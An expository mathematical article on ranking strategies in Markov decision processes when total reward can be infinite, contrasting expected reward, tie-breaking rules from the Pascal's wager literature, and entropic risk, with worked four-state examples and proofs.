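# Comparing Strategies with a Chance of Infinite Total Reward: Expectation, Entropic Risk and Other Measures

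## Agents, strategies and total reward

An agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world and collects a reward at each step needs a way to compare strategies. A common way is to prefer the strategy with the highest average total reward. If the process has no fixed end, though, the total may grow without limit, and several strategies may each have some chance of an infinite total. The average is then infinite for all of them, and the agent needs another measure to tell them apart. One candidate is entropic risk, long familiar in finance, which gives low outcomes extra weight and usually stays finite where the average does not.

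The problem arises in fields such as operations research, reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) and formal verification (proving properties of hardware and software). They all use much the same mathematical model.

### The model and an example

The model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which operations researchers developed in the 1950s. It has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and at least one available action in each state. As Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, at each step the agent first chooses an available action. Chance then selects the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. If Δ(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, then for each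 s and a these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′.

A reward function r assigns each state s a number r(s), which the agent collects every time it visits s. Forejt and colleagues also assign rewards to actions, which changes how rewards are added up but little else. A reward can stand for money, delivered data packets, or anything else the modeller wants to count. Rewards here are zero or positive; negative rewards raise difficulties of their own.

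Since every state has an available action, a run of the process never stops. To model something that ends, we add a state that gives zero reward and leads only to itself.

*Entropic risk for turn-based stochastic games* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-state example that is small enough to check by hand and shows the whole difficulty of comparing strategies with a chance of infinite total reward. The agent starts in s1.

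| State | Reward at each visit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2 | Under "risk": s2 or s3, with probability 1/2 each. Under "safe": s4 |
| s2 | 2 | s2 again, forever |
| s3 | 0 | s3 again, forever |
| s4 | 4 | s3 |

The agent makes its only real choice at the start. If it picks "risk", it moves to s2 or s3 with equal probability. In s2 it collects 2 at every step forever, while in s3 it collects nothing more. If it picks "safe", it passes through s4, collects 4 there, and then ends up in s3.

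### Strategies

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. It maps every possible history (a finite sequence of states and actions so far) to a probability distribution over the actions now available. Other authors call it a "policy", "scheduler" or "adversary".

This definition lets the agent use the whole history and choose actions at random. A memoryless deterministic strategy always takes the same action in a given state, so a list of one action per state describes it completely. A finite model has only finitely many such lists. With two actions in each of ten states there are 1,024, whereas there are infinitely many strategies that use the history. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) calls an intermediate class of strategies Markov. Their choice of action may depend on the current state and the number of steps so far, but not on the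 rest of the past.

Whether memory helps depends on the agent's objective, and Forejt and colleagues give a case where it does. Three states in a row have rewards 1, 2 and 0. In the first state the agent may wait or move on, from the second it must move to the third, and it then stays there. Only the reward of the state it occupies after exactly three steps counts. The best plan is to wait twice and then move, which gets 2. No memoryless strategy can carry out this plan, because the agent would have to act differently on different visits to the first state. If it always waits it gets 1, and if it always moves it gets 0. Randomizing does not help either, because an agent that moves with probability m at each visit to the first state gets (1 − m)²(1 + m) on average, which is never more than 1.

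Here, the agent needs to track time only because there is a deadline. When it instead maximises the expected total reward over an endless run, memoryless deterministic strategies are enough, as Baier and colleagues note from earlier work. This makes a best strategy considerably easier to compute, but the result does not carry over to every other way of ranking strategies.

In the four-state example, the agent chooses only once, at the start, so it has nothing useful to remember. It has two memoryless deterministic strategies, which we call "risk" and "safe" after their actions. The agent can also randomise, taking "risk" with probability θ and "safe" otherwise, for any θ from 0 to 1. Its chance of reaching s2 is then θ/2.

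Once the agent has settled on a strategy, the run depends only on chance, and every event along it has a definite probability. Single infinite runs often have probability zero, as one particular endless sequence of coin tosses does. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) therefore follows the standard construction, which first assigns a probability to each finite beginning of a run by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. A theorem of measure theory then extends these probabilities, in exactly one way, to the sets of infinite runs that matter in practice. The set of runs with infinite total reward is one of these, so it has a probability under every strategy.

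### Adding an opponent

Baier and colleagues prove their results for a wider class of models, turn-based stochastic games, in which two players divide the states between them. In each state, the owner picks the action and chance determines the next state, as before. Maximizer wants high rewards and Minimizer wants low ones, so Maximizer judges a strategy by how well it does against Minimizer's most damaging reply. A Markov decision process is the special case in which one player owns every state. The four-state example is such a process, and Maximizer owns all four states.

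If a player's opponents all use fixed stationary strategies, in which each choice depends only on the current state, their behaviour becomes part of the player's environment. Neyman points out in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that the player then faces a problem equivalent to a Markov decision process.

The opponent can also represent uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Letting a hostile player choose among the plausible probabilities gives a cautious estimate of a strategy's value. However, the one-player model is enough for studying how to compare infinite prospects.

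### Total reward

The total reward of a run, X, is the plain sum of all the rewards along it:

X = r(first state) + r(second state) + r(third state) + …

An infinite sequence of rewards does not always have a sum. If a run gave rewards of +1 and −1 in turn, the running total would alternate between 1 and 0 forever. With rewards of zero or more, the running total never falls, so it either approaches a finite number, which is then the total, or eventually passes every bound, in which case the total is ∞. The total reward X therefore always exists and lies in [0, ∞].

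In a model with finitely many states, a run's total reward is infinite exactly when the run collects positive rewards infinitely often. The model has a smallest positive reward, so such a run adds at least that amount infinitely often. (With infinitely many states, rewards of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on could go on forever and still add up to 2.) An agent can therefore get an infinite total by staying forever in any loop that gives a positive reward on each round. The total is ∞ whether the loop gives 0.01 per round or 1,000,000.

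In the example, the total reward under "safe" is 2 + 4 + 0 + 0 + … = 6. Under "risk", it is 2 + 0 + 0 + … = 2 if the agent lands in s3, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … = ∞ if it lands in s2.

Much of the literature avoids infinite total reward, usually by discounting, which multiplies the reward of the nth step by λⁿ for some fixed λ below 1. With λ = 0.9, a reward of 2 at every step forever, with the first counted in full, has a discounted total of 20. Another approach is to use the long-run average reward per step. This is also finite, but it ignores anything the agent earns only once, so "safe" has an average of 0 despite earning 6 units.

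Su and colleagues keep the undiscounted sum because discounting is not always equivalent to random termination, although people often read a discount factor as the chance that the process survives another step. The two models have the same best strategies for an agent that maximises the average, but can have very different ones for a risk-averse agent. To keep totals finite without discounting, Su and colleagues assume that the process is transient, meaning that under every memoryless deterministic strategy, the expected number of visits to each state is finite, apart from one final state that gives no reward. The four-state example violates this assumption because after "risk" the agent has a one-half chance of visiting s2 infinitely often, which makes the expected number of visits to s2 infinite.

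### Ranking uncertain totals

A strategy generally determines only a probability distribution over total rewards, so ranking strategies means ranking these distributions.

The standard criterion is the expectation, E[X]. When there are finitely many possible totals, all of them finite, this is the sum of each total times its probability; in general the sum becomes an integral. Bertrand and colleagues distinguish two orders of averaging. One can total the rewards in each run and average over runs, or average the reward at each step and add up the averages. For non-negative rewards both give the same expected total, but only the first computes the totals of whole runs, on which any criterion that treats high and low totals differently depends.

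Baier and colleagues use a lottery to show that the expectation does not account for risk. A player wins 2,000,000 times the stake with probability one in a million, and otherwise loses the stake. The expected payout is twice the stake, so someone who maximises expectation bets everything and almost always ends up with nothing.

A utility function u can describe a different attitude to risk. It assigns a number to each total reward, and the agent ranks strategies by the average of those numbers, E[u(X)], instead of the average total. For example, u(x) = √x rises more and more slowly, so an extra unit adds less utility when the total is already large. Keeping a stake of one unit has a utility of 1, while the lottery has an average utility of √2,000,000 divided by a million, or about 0.0014, so an agent with this utility function keeps its money.

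Utilities are awkward to read, since 0.0014 is not an amount of anything. The certainty equivalent translates them back into units of reward. It is the sure total c that the agent ranks exactly equal to the uncertain one:

u(c) = E[u(X)], or c = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]).

The utility function u must be continuous and strictly increasing for the certainty equivalent c to be a single number. In the lottery, c is the square of 0.0014…, or two millionths of a unit, so the agent would swap its ticket for any larger sure sum. With u(x) = x, the certainty equivalent is the expectation, 2 units. Entropic risk is also a certainty equivalent, for an exponential utility function.

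A utility function for total rewards must also assign a value to a total of ∞. The lottery doesn't show what that value should be, because both its outcomes are finite. The problem is unavoidable in the four-state example, where "safe" yields 6 for certain and "risk" yields 2 or ∞ with equal probability. Which should the agent choose? And by what measure would a version of "risk" that leads to s2 nine times out of ten be better than one that leads there once in a million times?

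## Why expected reward cannot rank strategies with a chance of infinite reward

In the four-state example, expected total reward is higher for "risk", at ½ · 2 + ½ · ∞ = ∞, than for "safe", at 6. But the expectation is also infinite for a version of "risk" that leads to s2 nine times out of ten, and for one that leads there once in a million times. An agent that compares strategies only by expectation has no reason to prefer one of these versions to the other. How common such ties are depends on exactly when the expectation is infinite.

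### Where infinite reward comes from

Suppose the agent uses a memoryless strategy, either deterministic or randomised with fixed probabilities in each state. The probabilities for the next state then depend only on the current state, so the model becomes a Markov chain. Some of its states form recurrent classes. Once the run enters a recurrent class, it never leaves, and it visits every state in the class again and again. The remaining states are transient, meaning the run visits them only finitely often. In a finite model, the run eventually enters a recurrent class with probability 1.

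Liu and Koenig (2005), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, sort recurrent classes by their rewards. When no reward is negative, there are two kinds. In a zero class every reward is 0, so the agent earns nothing more after entering it. In a paying class at least one state has a positive reward, and because the run keeps returning to that state, the total is infinite with probability 1. (Liu and Koenig also allow negative rewards, but then they have to assume that expected gains and expected losses are never both infinite, since their sum would have no meaning.)

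Let q be the probability that the total reward is infinite. The finite part is the set of runs with a finite total, and its probability is p = 1 − q. Under a memoryless strategy, q is the probability of ever entering a paying class. In the four-state example, {s2} is a paying class and {s3} is a zero class, so q is ½ under "risk" and 0 under "safe".

### When the expectation is infinite

For a memoryless strategy in a finite model with non-negative rewards, E[X] = ∞ exactly when q > 0. The proof has two halves.

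Suppose first that q > 0. X exceeds every finite number M on the runs with an infinite total, so E[X] ≥ qM for every M, and hence E[X] = ∞. We do not need the strategy to be memoryless for this half of the proof.

Now suppose q = 0. Every recurrent class that the run can reach is then a zero class, so the agent earns rewards only in transient states. Let N be the number of states. From any transient state, some path leads into a recurrent class, and the shortest such path takes fewer than N steps because it never visits a state twice. So from each transient state, the run has a positive probability of entering a recurrent class within N steps. Let ε be the smallest of these probabilities, which is positive because there are finitely many states.

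Every block of N steps therefore gives the run a chance of at least ε to leave the transient states for good. The probability that it is still among them after k blocks is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. Adding up over all blocks, we get

expected number of steps in transient states ≤ N · (1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + …) = N/ε.

If R is the largest reward in the model, then E[X] ≤ RN/ε, which is finite. ∎

The second half works because the probability of a long stay in the transient states falls exponentially with its length (the number of steps has a "geometric tail"), while the total reward grows only in proportion to time, as Liu and Koenig also stress. Consider a machine that earns 3 units per step and breaks down for good with probability 1/10 after each step. It could run for a million steps, but its chance of surviving the first hundred is about 1 in 38,000. On average, it works for ten steps and earns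 30 units.

The same proof covers strategies with finite memory, such as a counter that stops at ten. We can treat each pair of a state and a memory content as one state of a larger model. The larger model is still finite, and the strategy is memoryless in it.

### An infinite expectation without a chance of infinite reward

With unlimited memory, a strategy can have an infinite expected total reward even though the total it receives is always finite. An old example is the St. Petersburg gamble, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units if the first heads comes on toss n.

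Three states are enough to turn this gamble into a strategy. The agent starts in "toss", which has a reward of 0. From there the run stays in "toss" with probability ½ (tails) and moves to "loop" with probability ½ (heads). Each visit to "loop" pays 1 unit, and the agent can either stay there or leave for "end", where it earns nothing forever. The agent counts the tosses. If heads comes on toss n, it spends exactly 2ⁿ steps in "loop" and then leaves. Its expected total is

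E[X] = ½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Yet X is finite on every run. Even if the coin never lands heads, which has probability 0, the agent stays in "toss" and earns nothing. So q = 0 although E[X] = ∞, and the equivalence fails.

The proof fails at the geometric tail. Whenever m is a power of 2, the agent has a 1/m chance of collecting more than m units, and this chance shrinks too slowly for the average to stay finite. An agent with finite memory could not produce such a tail, because it would have to remember arbitrarily large numbers. Most runs still yield little, with half yielding 2 units and only one in 512 yielding more than 1,000. The gamble is famous because an agent that maximises expectation should give up any finite sum to play it, which strikes most people as absurd.

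The counterexample also limits a remark by Baier and colleagues, who state the equivalence for "any strategy profile". They call any pair of strategies, one for each player, a profile, but they define probabilities and expectations only for profiles of memoryless deterministic strategies. The remark is correct for those profiles. For strategies in general, one half of the equivalence is false, because an infinite expectation does not guarantee a positive chance of infinite reward. Their companion claim, that entropic risk is infinite only when infinite reward is certain, holds for all strategies, so the St. Petersburg strategy has a finite entropic risk.

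However, the exception can occur in a finite model only if another strategy has a positive chance of an infinite total. Memoryless deterministic strategies are enough to maximise expected total reward, so if any strategy in the model has an infinite expectation, a memoryless deterministic strategy does too. By the equivalence, that memoryless strategy has a positive chance of an infinite total. In the coin model, it is the strategy that enters "loop" and never leaves. Its total is infinite with certainty, but it has the same expectation as the St. Petersburg strategy, which never earns an infinite total and earns 2 units half of the time.

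### What the expectation no longer distinguishes

Among memoryless strategies, then, the expectation still ranks those with q = 0 against each other and puts every strategy with q > 0 above them. But it doesn't distinguish between strategies with q > 0.

Expected reward ignores the size of q. A strategy with a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite total has the same expectation as a strategy with a one-in-a-billion chance of missing it. In the four-state example, an agent that takes "risk" with probability θ = one in a billion and otherwise plays "safe" maximises expected reward just as well as an agent that always takes "risk".

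Expected reward also doesn't reflect the size of the finite total. Suppose that the unlucky branch of "risk" passes through a new state with a single reward of 1,000,000 on its way to s3. The possible totals are now 1,000,002 and ∞ instead of 2 and ∞. The new version is at least as good whatever happens and much better half the time, but its expectation is still ∞.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, uses stochastic dominance to compare gambles. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it gives at least as high a probability of reaching that level. For gambles with finitely many outcomes and finite utilities, improving any possible outcome while leaving the others alone raises the expected utility, so the expectation always agrees with dominance. Easwaran cites an argument by Tarsney that this agreement may be the only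 property that all reasonable decision theories share. The agreement fails when expectations are infinite. The version of "risk" with the extra 1,000,000 dominates the original, and a version that leads to s2 nine times out of ten dominates one that leads there once in a million, yet the agent is indifferent in both cases.

The ties also undermine the usual reason for maximising expected utility in the first place. That reason is the Expected Utility Theorem, which starts from axioms about an agent's preferences between gambles. If the preferences satisfy the axioms, then we can assign a real number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, follows the philosopher Edward McClennen in pointing out that infinite utilities conflict with the axioms themselves. Three of them fail:

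| Axiom | What it requires | How an infinite expectation breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Better prizes | With the probabilities unchanged, prefer the gamble with the better prize | Improving the finite part makes no difference |
| Better chances | With the prizes unchanged, prefer the gamble with the higher chance of the better prize | Raising q from one positive value to another makes no difference |
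| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No gamble between 6 units and ∞ is exactly as good as 7 units |

The failure of continuity is perhaps the least obvious. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson picture a dial that controls the probability of the best outcome. As we turn it down, a gamble between 6 units and an infinite total should at some point become exactly as good as a guaranteed 7 units. But the expectation stays at ∞ until the dial reaches zero, and then it drops to 6. Hájek and Jackson note that the classical theories of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey all contain some version of the continuity axiom and so rule out infinite utilities.

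Two infinite prospects can tie because their total rewards X are the same, or because their distributions of X differ but have the same expectation. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, describe two choices that they consider easy. The first is between an eternity of moderate happiness and an eternity of ecstasy. The second is between a 0.000001 chance and a 0.999999 chance of the same eternity, with annihilation as the alternative. The first choice corresponds to one between a loop that gives small rewards and a loop that gives large ones. Both totals are ∞, so an agent that cares only about X must be indifferent, whatever criterion it applies to X. In the second choice, the distributions of X differ, but expected reward cannot rank the options because it is ∞ for both.

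Jackson and Rogers conclude that such ties are a structural problem with decision theory and no reason to doubt that we can rank infinite goods. They suggest comparing infinite rewards by the limit of their ratio. For the two versions of "risk" from the start of this section, the expected reward after T steps, for large T, is about 1.8T in the nine-in-ten version and 0.000002T in the one-in-a-million version, so the ratio tends to 900,000. The method distinguishes between different chances of infinite reward. It also distinguishes a rich loop from a poor one, as average reward per step does. But any fixed sum becomes negligible as T grows, so the extra 1,000,000 on the unlucky branch still doesn't affect the comparison.

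### How the standard theory avoids the problem

These ties do not arise in most work on expected total reward because it assumes that the relevant expectations are finite. Liu and Koenig explain that a planner can compare strategies meaningfully only if the best values are finite, because strategies with infinite values are indistinguishable.

When all rewards are non-negative, the usual condition is that every strategy has a finite expected total from every state. By the argument above, it is enough to check the memoryless deterministic strategies, and the condition holds exactly when none of them can enter a recurrent class with a positive reward. The four-state example fails this condition because of s2, and would fail it even if "risk" led to s2 with a probability of only one in a billion.

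For costs, which we can write as rewards of zero or less, the condition is much weaker, requiring only that at least one strategy have a finite expected total from every state. This is because an agent that minimises cost will avoid infinite values if it can. An agent that maximises reward will seek out an infinite value if any strategy offers one, so a single such strategy is enough to spoil the ranking at the top. With rewards of both signs, both conditions apply. The expected sum of the positive rewards must be finite under every strategy, and the expected sum of the negative rewards must be finite under at least one.

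These assumptions are sensible for tasks that are supposed to end. If a model of a robot delivering a parcel allows an infinite total reward, the modeller has probably made a mistake, such as rewarding the robot again each time it passes the door. The assumptions fit badly when the aim is to keep something going. Suppose a server receives a small reward for every request and may fail permanently. If good maintenance gives it some chance of never failing, that chance separates a good strategy from a bad one, but the finiteness condition excludes the model.

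### The same tie in Pascal's wager

Philosophers met this problem in Pascal's wager, where they couldn't assume it away. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence because the possible gain is infinite and the stake is finite. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) reconstructs the argument from three premises. First, a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability g. Second, if God exists, wagering for God brings salvation, which has infinite utility, and every other outcome has finite utility. Third, rationality requires the action with the highest expected utility. Wagering for God then has an expected utility of g · ∞ + (a finite term) = ∞, while wagering against God has a finite expected utility.

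Hájek, building on observations by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, grants all three premises but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, your chance of the infinite reward falls from g to g/2, but g/2 · ∞ is also ∞. You could also roll a die and wager for God only on a six, or only if your lottery ticket wins. These randomised plans, which decision theorists call mixed strategies, all have the same expected utility as wagering outright.

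Even someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer might end up wagering for God one day. If the person gives this a positive probability, having a beer has infinite expected utility too. The same is true of every other action, so expected utility cannot rank any action above another.

The same collapse occurs in the four-state example if s4 leads to s2 with probability one in a billion and to s3 otherwise. "Safe" then also has infinite expected reward, so expected reward cannot rank the two strategies. In the original model, it ranks "risk" above "safe" only because the modeller set one probability to exactly zero. Many philosophers think a rational agent should assign probability zero only to contradictions, and a cautious engineer might similarly hesitate to rule out a rare transition.

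Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replies that randomising only postpones the decision, because a person who rolls the die and loses faces the same choice again. If they roll the same die each time, they will eventually get a six with probability 1, provided there is time for enough rolls. But if the dice instead have 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on sides, and only a one counts as a win, the chance of never winning is ¾ · 8/9 · 15/16 · 24/25 · … = ½. (Like the St. Petersburg strategy, this plan requires an agent that can count without limit.) Hájek adds that after a losing toss the person's expected utility is still infinite whatever they do next, so maximising it doesn't require them to try again. And many decision processes don't allow a second attempt; for example, an agent that lands in s3 stays there.

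### Ranking by the chance of the infinite prize

A more direct reply is to add a tie-breaking rule. Hájek quotes George Schlesinger's proposal that when expectations are infinite, one should "try and increase the probability of obtaining the prospective prize". For total reward, this means ranking strategies by q. The rule ranks the two versions of "risk" correctly, and it ranks "risk" above every mixture of "risk" and "safe".

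Hájek and Jackson wonder what the rule should rank in Pascal's case, since a person may only be able to try to believe, or intend to. This worry does not arise in a Markov decision process, where the options are the strategies and each has a definite q. Bartha reports another complaint, that the rule looks ad hoc. For finite prizes it is the better-chances axiom, but someone who extends it to infinite prizes needs to explain how it fits with the rest of decision theory.

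The rule also has a more practical defect, since it cannot rank strategies with the same q. It does not distinguish the original "risk" from the version with an extra 1,000,000 on the unlucky branch, or the St. Petersburg strategy from one that stays in "loop" twice as long after every sequence of tosses. The last two both have infinite expectations and q = 0, although the longer stay always yields twice the reward. Mark Colyvan proposed comparing gambles in pairs, an idea Easwaran develops. If we subtract one total from the other for each sequence of tosses and then average the differences, the longer stay ranks higher. But when both totals are infinite, the difference ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

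Bartha's own solution gives Schlesinger's rule the framework it lacked. In place of a utility for each outcome, it uses relative utilities, which are ratios. We choose a base point Z that is no better than outcomes A and B. When all utilities are finite, the utility of A relative to B is

(u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

Bartha defines the ratio for the infinite case directly from preferences. It is infinite if the agent thinks that any gamble between A and Z is at least as good as B, however small the chance of A. The agent then maximises expected utility relative to the best possible outcome. In the wager, salvation scores 1 relative to itself and every finite outcome scores 0. Wagering outright therefore has an expected score of g, and tossing a coin has g/2, so ordinary arithmetic is enough to rank them. This approach requires giving up only the continuity axiom of the Expected Utility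 Theorem.

If we apply the method to total reward with ∞ as the best outcome, every finite total scores 0, so a strategy's score is q. Bartha acknowledges that such a table loses the differences between finite prizes, and recovers them by measuring against a finite prize instead. But a gamble that includes the infinite prize then scores ∞ again, so neither table shows the value of its finite part.

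For ties, Bartha adds a step that discards any option another one dominates, moves the base point up to the worst remaining outcome and recalculates. This picks the version of "risk" with the extra 1,000,000, but it doesn't separate every pair. Suppose two strategies each have a one-half chance of an infinite total, and on the other half of the runs one yields 0 or 10 with equal probability and the other yields 6 or 3. Neither dominates, and both score ½ from any finite base point, although their finite parts average 5 and 4.5. Bartha also proves the results only for decisions with finitely many actions and states of the world, whereas a strategy can have infinitely many possible totals.

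The infinite ratio comes from a preference for any chance of salvation over any finite prize, which Bartha acknowledges is the starting point of the argument. Relative utilities show that this preference is coherent, but they give no reason to adopt it. An agent doesn't share it if it would rather have 6 units for certain than a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite total and 2 units otherwise.

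One of Hájek's reformulations of the wager handles the finite part better. It gives each outcome an earthly value and a heavenly value and averages the two separately. The agent compares the heavenly averages first and uses the earthly ones only to break ties. For total reward, this means comparing q first and then the average contribution of the finite part, much as some planners compare the probability of reaching a goal before the cost of reaching it. The strategy with a finite part of 0 or 10 now ranks above the one with 6 or 3. Another reformulation replaces ∞ with ω, an infinite number from John Conway's surreal numbers, in which ω/2 is smaller than ω. It produces the same order as long as the probabilities are ordinary real numbers.

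Hájek rejects both as versions of Pascal's argument because they allow values greater than that of salvation, such as ω + 1, while Pascal held that nothing could be added to salvation. This objection is weak for an agent that collects rewards, since nobody claims that its infinite total is the best thing conceivable.

Two other difficulties do carry over. The finite part can itself have an infinite average, for example if the agent gets an infinite total with probability ½ and plays the St. Petersburg gamble otherwise. The agent will also give up any finite amount of reward for the slightest increase in q. For example, it prefers a 0.500001 chance of an infinite total, with nothing otherwise, to a 0.5 chance of an infinite total, with a million units otherwise.

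Ranking by q, relative utilities and the two-part order all share this last feature because they treat an infinite total as infinitely better than any finite one. Continuity fails for each of them for the same reason. An agent that satisfies continuity and the other axioms must give an infinite total a finite utility, since the Expected Utility Theorem then assigns a real number to every outcome.

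## How entropic risk gives a chance of infinite reward a finite value

An exponential utility function, such as u(x) = 1 − b^(−γx), gives an infinite total a finite utility. Here x is the total reward, the base b is above 1, and the positive risk factor γ sets how heavily low totals count. The utility is 0 for a total of 0 and rises more and more slowly towards 1 as the total grows, so we give an infinite total a utility of 1. With b = 2 and γ = 1, a total of 2 has a utility of 3/4 and a total of 6 has a utility of 63/64. Going from 2 to 6 therefore adds 15 times as much utility as going from 6 to ∞.

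In the four-state example, "safe" has a utility of 63/64, or about 0.98. "Risk" has an average utility of ½ · ¾ + ½ · 1 = 0.875, so this agent prefers "safe". Entropic risk translates such averages back into units of reward:

ERisk(X) = −(1/γ) log_b E[b^(−γX)].

This is the certainty equivalent for u. The formula omits the "1 −" in the utility function because maximising the average of 1 − b^(−γX) is the same as minimising the average of b^(−γX). That average, E[b^(−γX)], is the negative exponential utility, which lies between 0 and 1 when rewards are non-negative. Lower values of it are better, whereas a higher entropic risk is better.

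### The formula step by step

Baier and colleagues illustrate the formula with a total reward that is 1, 2, 4 or 5 with probability ¼ each. With b = e and γ = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Map each total x to e^(−x). This gives 0.368, 0.135, 0.018 and 0.007.
2. Average the four numbers, which gives 0.132.
3. Map the average back to a total by taking −ln, which gives about 2.02.

The agent would accept a sure 2.02 in place of the gamble, even though the mean of the four totals is 3. Entropic risk is never higher than the mean, because the utility function flattens out and each unit above the mean adds less utility than a unit below it takes away.

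The lowest total supplies 70% of the average in step 2, and the highest supplies about 1%. Improving the worst outcome from 1 to 2 therefore raises the entropic risk from 2.02 to 2.60, while improving the best from 5 to 50 raises it only from 2.024 to 2.037. Replacing the 50 with ∞ makes no difference to three decimal places, because b^(−γx) is already close to 0 when the total x is large and is exactly 0 when x is infinite.

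We can also get this 0 by following the run step by step. Baier and colleagues observe that b^(−γX) is a product with one factor b^(−γr) for each reward r along the run. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so the product never grows, and it tends to 0 exactly when the total reward is infinite. The entropic risk of the first T steps therefore converges to that of the endless run as T grows. The table shows this for "risk", again with b = 2 and γ = 1.

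| Steps counted | Expected reward of "risk" | Entropic risk of "risk" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.00 |

"Safe" scores 6 by both measures from the second step onwards. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore switches from "safe" to "risk" once it counts more than five steps. Under entropic risk with γ = 1, "safe" stays ahead for any number of steps, including infinitely many.

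The reward in the loop affects only how fast the entropic risk converges. If the reward per visit to s2 were 0.01 instead of 2, the entropic risk would still converge to 3, but it would take 717 visits instead of four to come within 0.01 of that value.

### When entropic risk is infinite

A strategy's entropic risk is infinite exactly when its total reward is infinite with probability 1. The proof has two halves.

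Suppose first that the total is infinite with probability 1. Then b^(−γX) is 0 with probability 1, so its average is 0. The logarithm of a number tends to −∞ as the number falls to 0, so the entropic risk is ∞.

Now suppose that the total is finite with probability p > 0. The chance that X is at most M rises towards p as M grows, so it is at least p/2 for some finite M. On those runs b^(−γX) is at least b^(−γM), and on all other runs it is at least 0. Hence

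E[b^(−γX)] ≥ (p/2) · b^(−γM) > 0, and so ERisk(X) ≤ M + (1/γ) log_b(2/p),

which is finite. ∎

The bound makes no assumption about totals above M, so it also covers the St. Petersburg strategy.

Strategies that guarantee an infinite total still tie, as they must under any criterion that looks only at X.

### The chance of infinite reward as a bonus

Entropic risk has a simple form when infinite reward is possible but not certain. We split the average into runs with a finite total and runs with an infinite total:

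E[b^(−γX)] = p · E[b^(−γX) | X < ∞] + q · 0.

The second term vanishes. Taking −(1/γ) log_b of both sides turns the remaining product into a sum:

ERisk(X) = ERisk(X | X < ∞) + (1/γ) log_b(1/p).

The first term is the entropic risk of the finite part, which is what the strategy would be worth if the agent knew the total would be finite. The second term is a bonus for the chance of infinite reward, and it depends only on p and the agent's attitude to risk.

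Under "risk" the finite part is a sure 2, and p is ½. With b = 2 and γ = 1 the bonus is log₂ 2 = 1, so "risk" scores 2 + 1 = 3. "Safe" has no chance of an infinite total and scores 6. The bonus grows as the chance of infinite reward rises:

| Chance of infinite reward, q | Chance of a finite total, p | Bonus | Score of "risk" with this q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.32 |
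| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 8.64 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 11.97 |

Halving the chance of missing the infinite total adds 1 unit, and dividing it by ten adds 3.32. An extra tenth of probability therefore adds more when q is already high. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.15 units, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1 unit. "Risk" overtakes "safe" when the bonus reaches 4, at p = 1/16, or q ≈ 0.94.

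With the same b and γ, entropic risk also ranks the pairs of strategies that have the same infinite expectation.

| Higher-ranked strategy | Score | Lower-ranked strategy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" with q = 0.9 | 5.32 | "Risk" with q = one in a million | 2.0000014 |
| "Risk" with an extra 1,000,000 on the unlucky branch | 1,000,003 | Original "risk" | 3 |
| ∞ half of the time, otherwise 6 or 3 | 4.83 | ∞ half of the time, otherwise 0 or 10 | 2.00 |
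| St. Petersburg strategy with every stay doubled | 4.96 | St. Petersburg strategy | 2.83 |

In the second row, the extra million raises the score by exactly a million. Adding the same amount to every finite total always raises the score by that amount, because an infinite total stays infinite.

In the third row, the bonus is the same for both strategies, so their ranking depends on the finite parts. The strategy with 6 or 3 ranks higher because it never yields less than 3, whereas the two-part order built from Hájek's earthly and heavenly values ranks it lower.

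For the St. Petersburg strategy, which yields 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the average is

½ · 2⁻² + ¼ · 2⁻⁴ + ⅛ · 2⁻⁸ + … ≈ 0.1411,

and −log₂ 0.1411 ≈ 2.83. The runs that yield only 2 units contribute 89% of this average. The long runs contribute almost nothing. So an agent with this attitude to risk would not give up 3 sure units to play the gamble.

Entropic risk satisfies the axioms that fail for infinite expectations. Better prizes and better chances both raise the score, and continuity holds. For example, with b = 2 and γ = 1, a fair coin toss between 6 units and an infinite total scores 6 + 1 = 7, so it is as good as a sure 7 units.

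Randomised strategies also no longer tie with the best one. An agent that takes "risk" with probability θ and "safe" otherwise has a negative exponential utility of θ/8 + (1 − θ)/64. As θ rises from 0 to 1, this utility increases and the entropic risk falls steadily from 6 to 3, so each value of θ ranks differently.

### What the risk factor does

If we keep b = 2 and let γ vary, "risk" scores 2 + 1/γ while "safe" always scores 6. The two scores are equal at γ = 1/4. A higher γ makes the agent more cautious, so it prefers "safe" above 1/4 and "risk" below it. At γ = 0.1, for example, "risk" scores 12.

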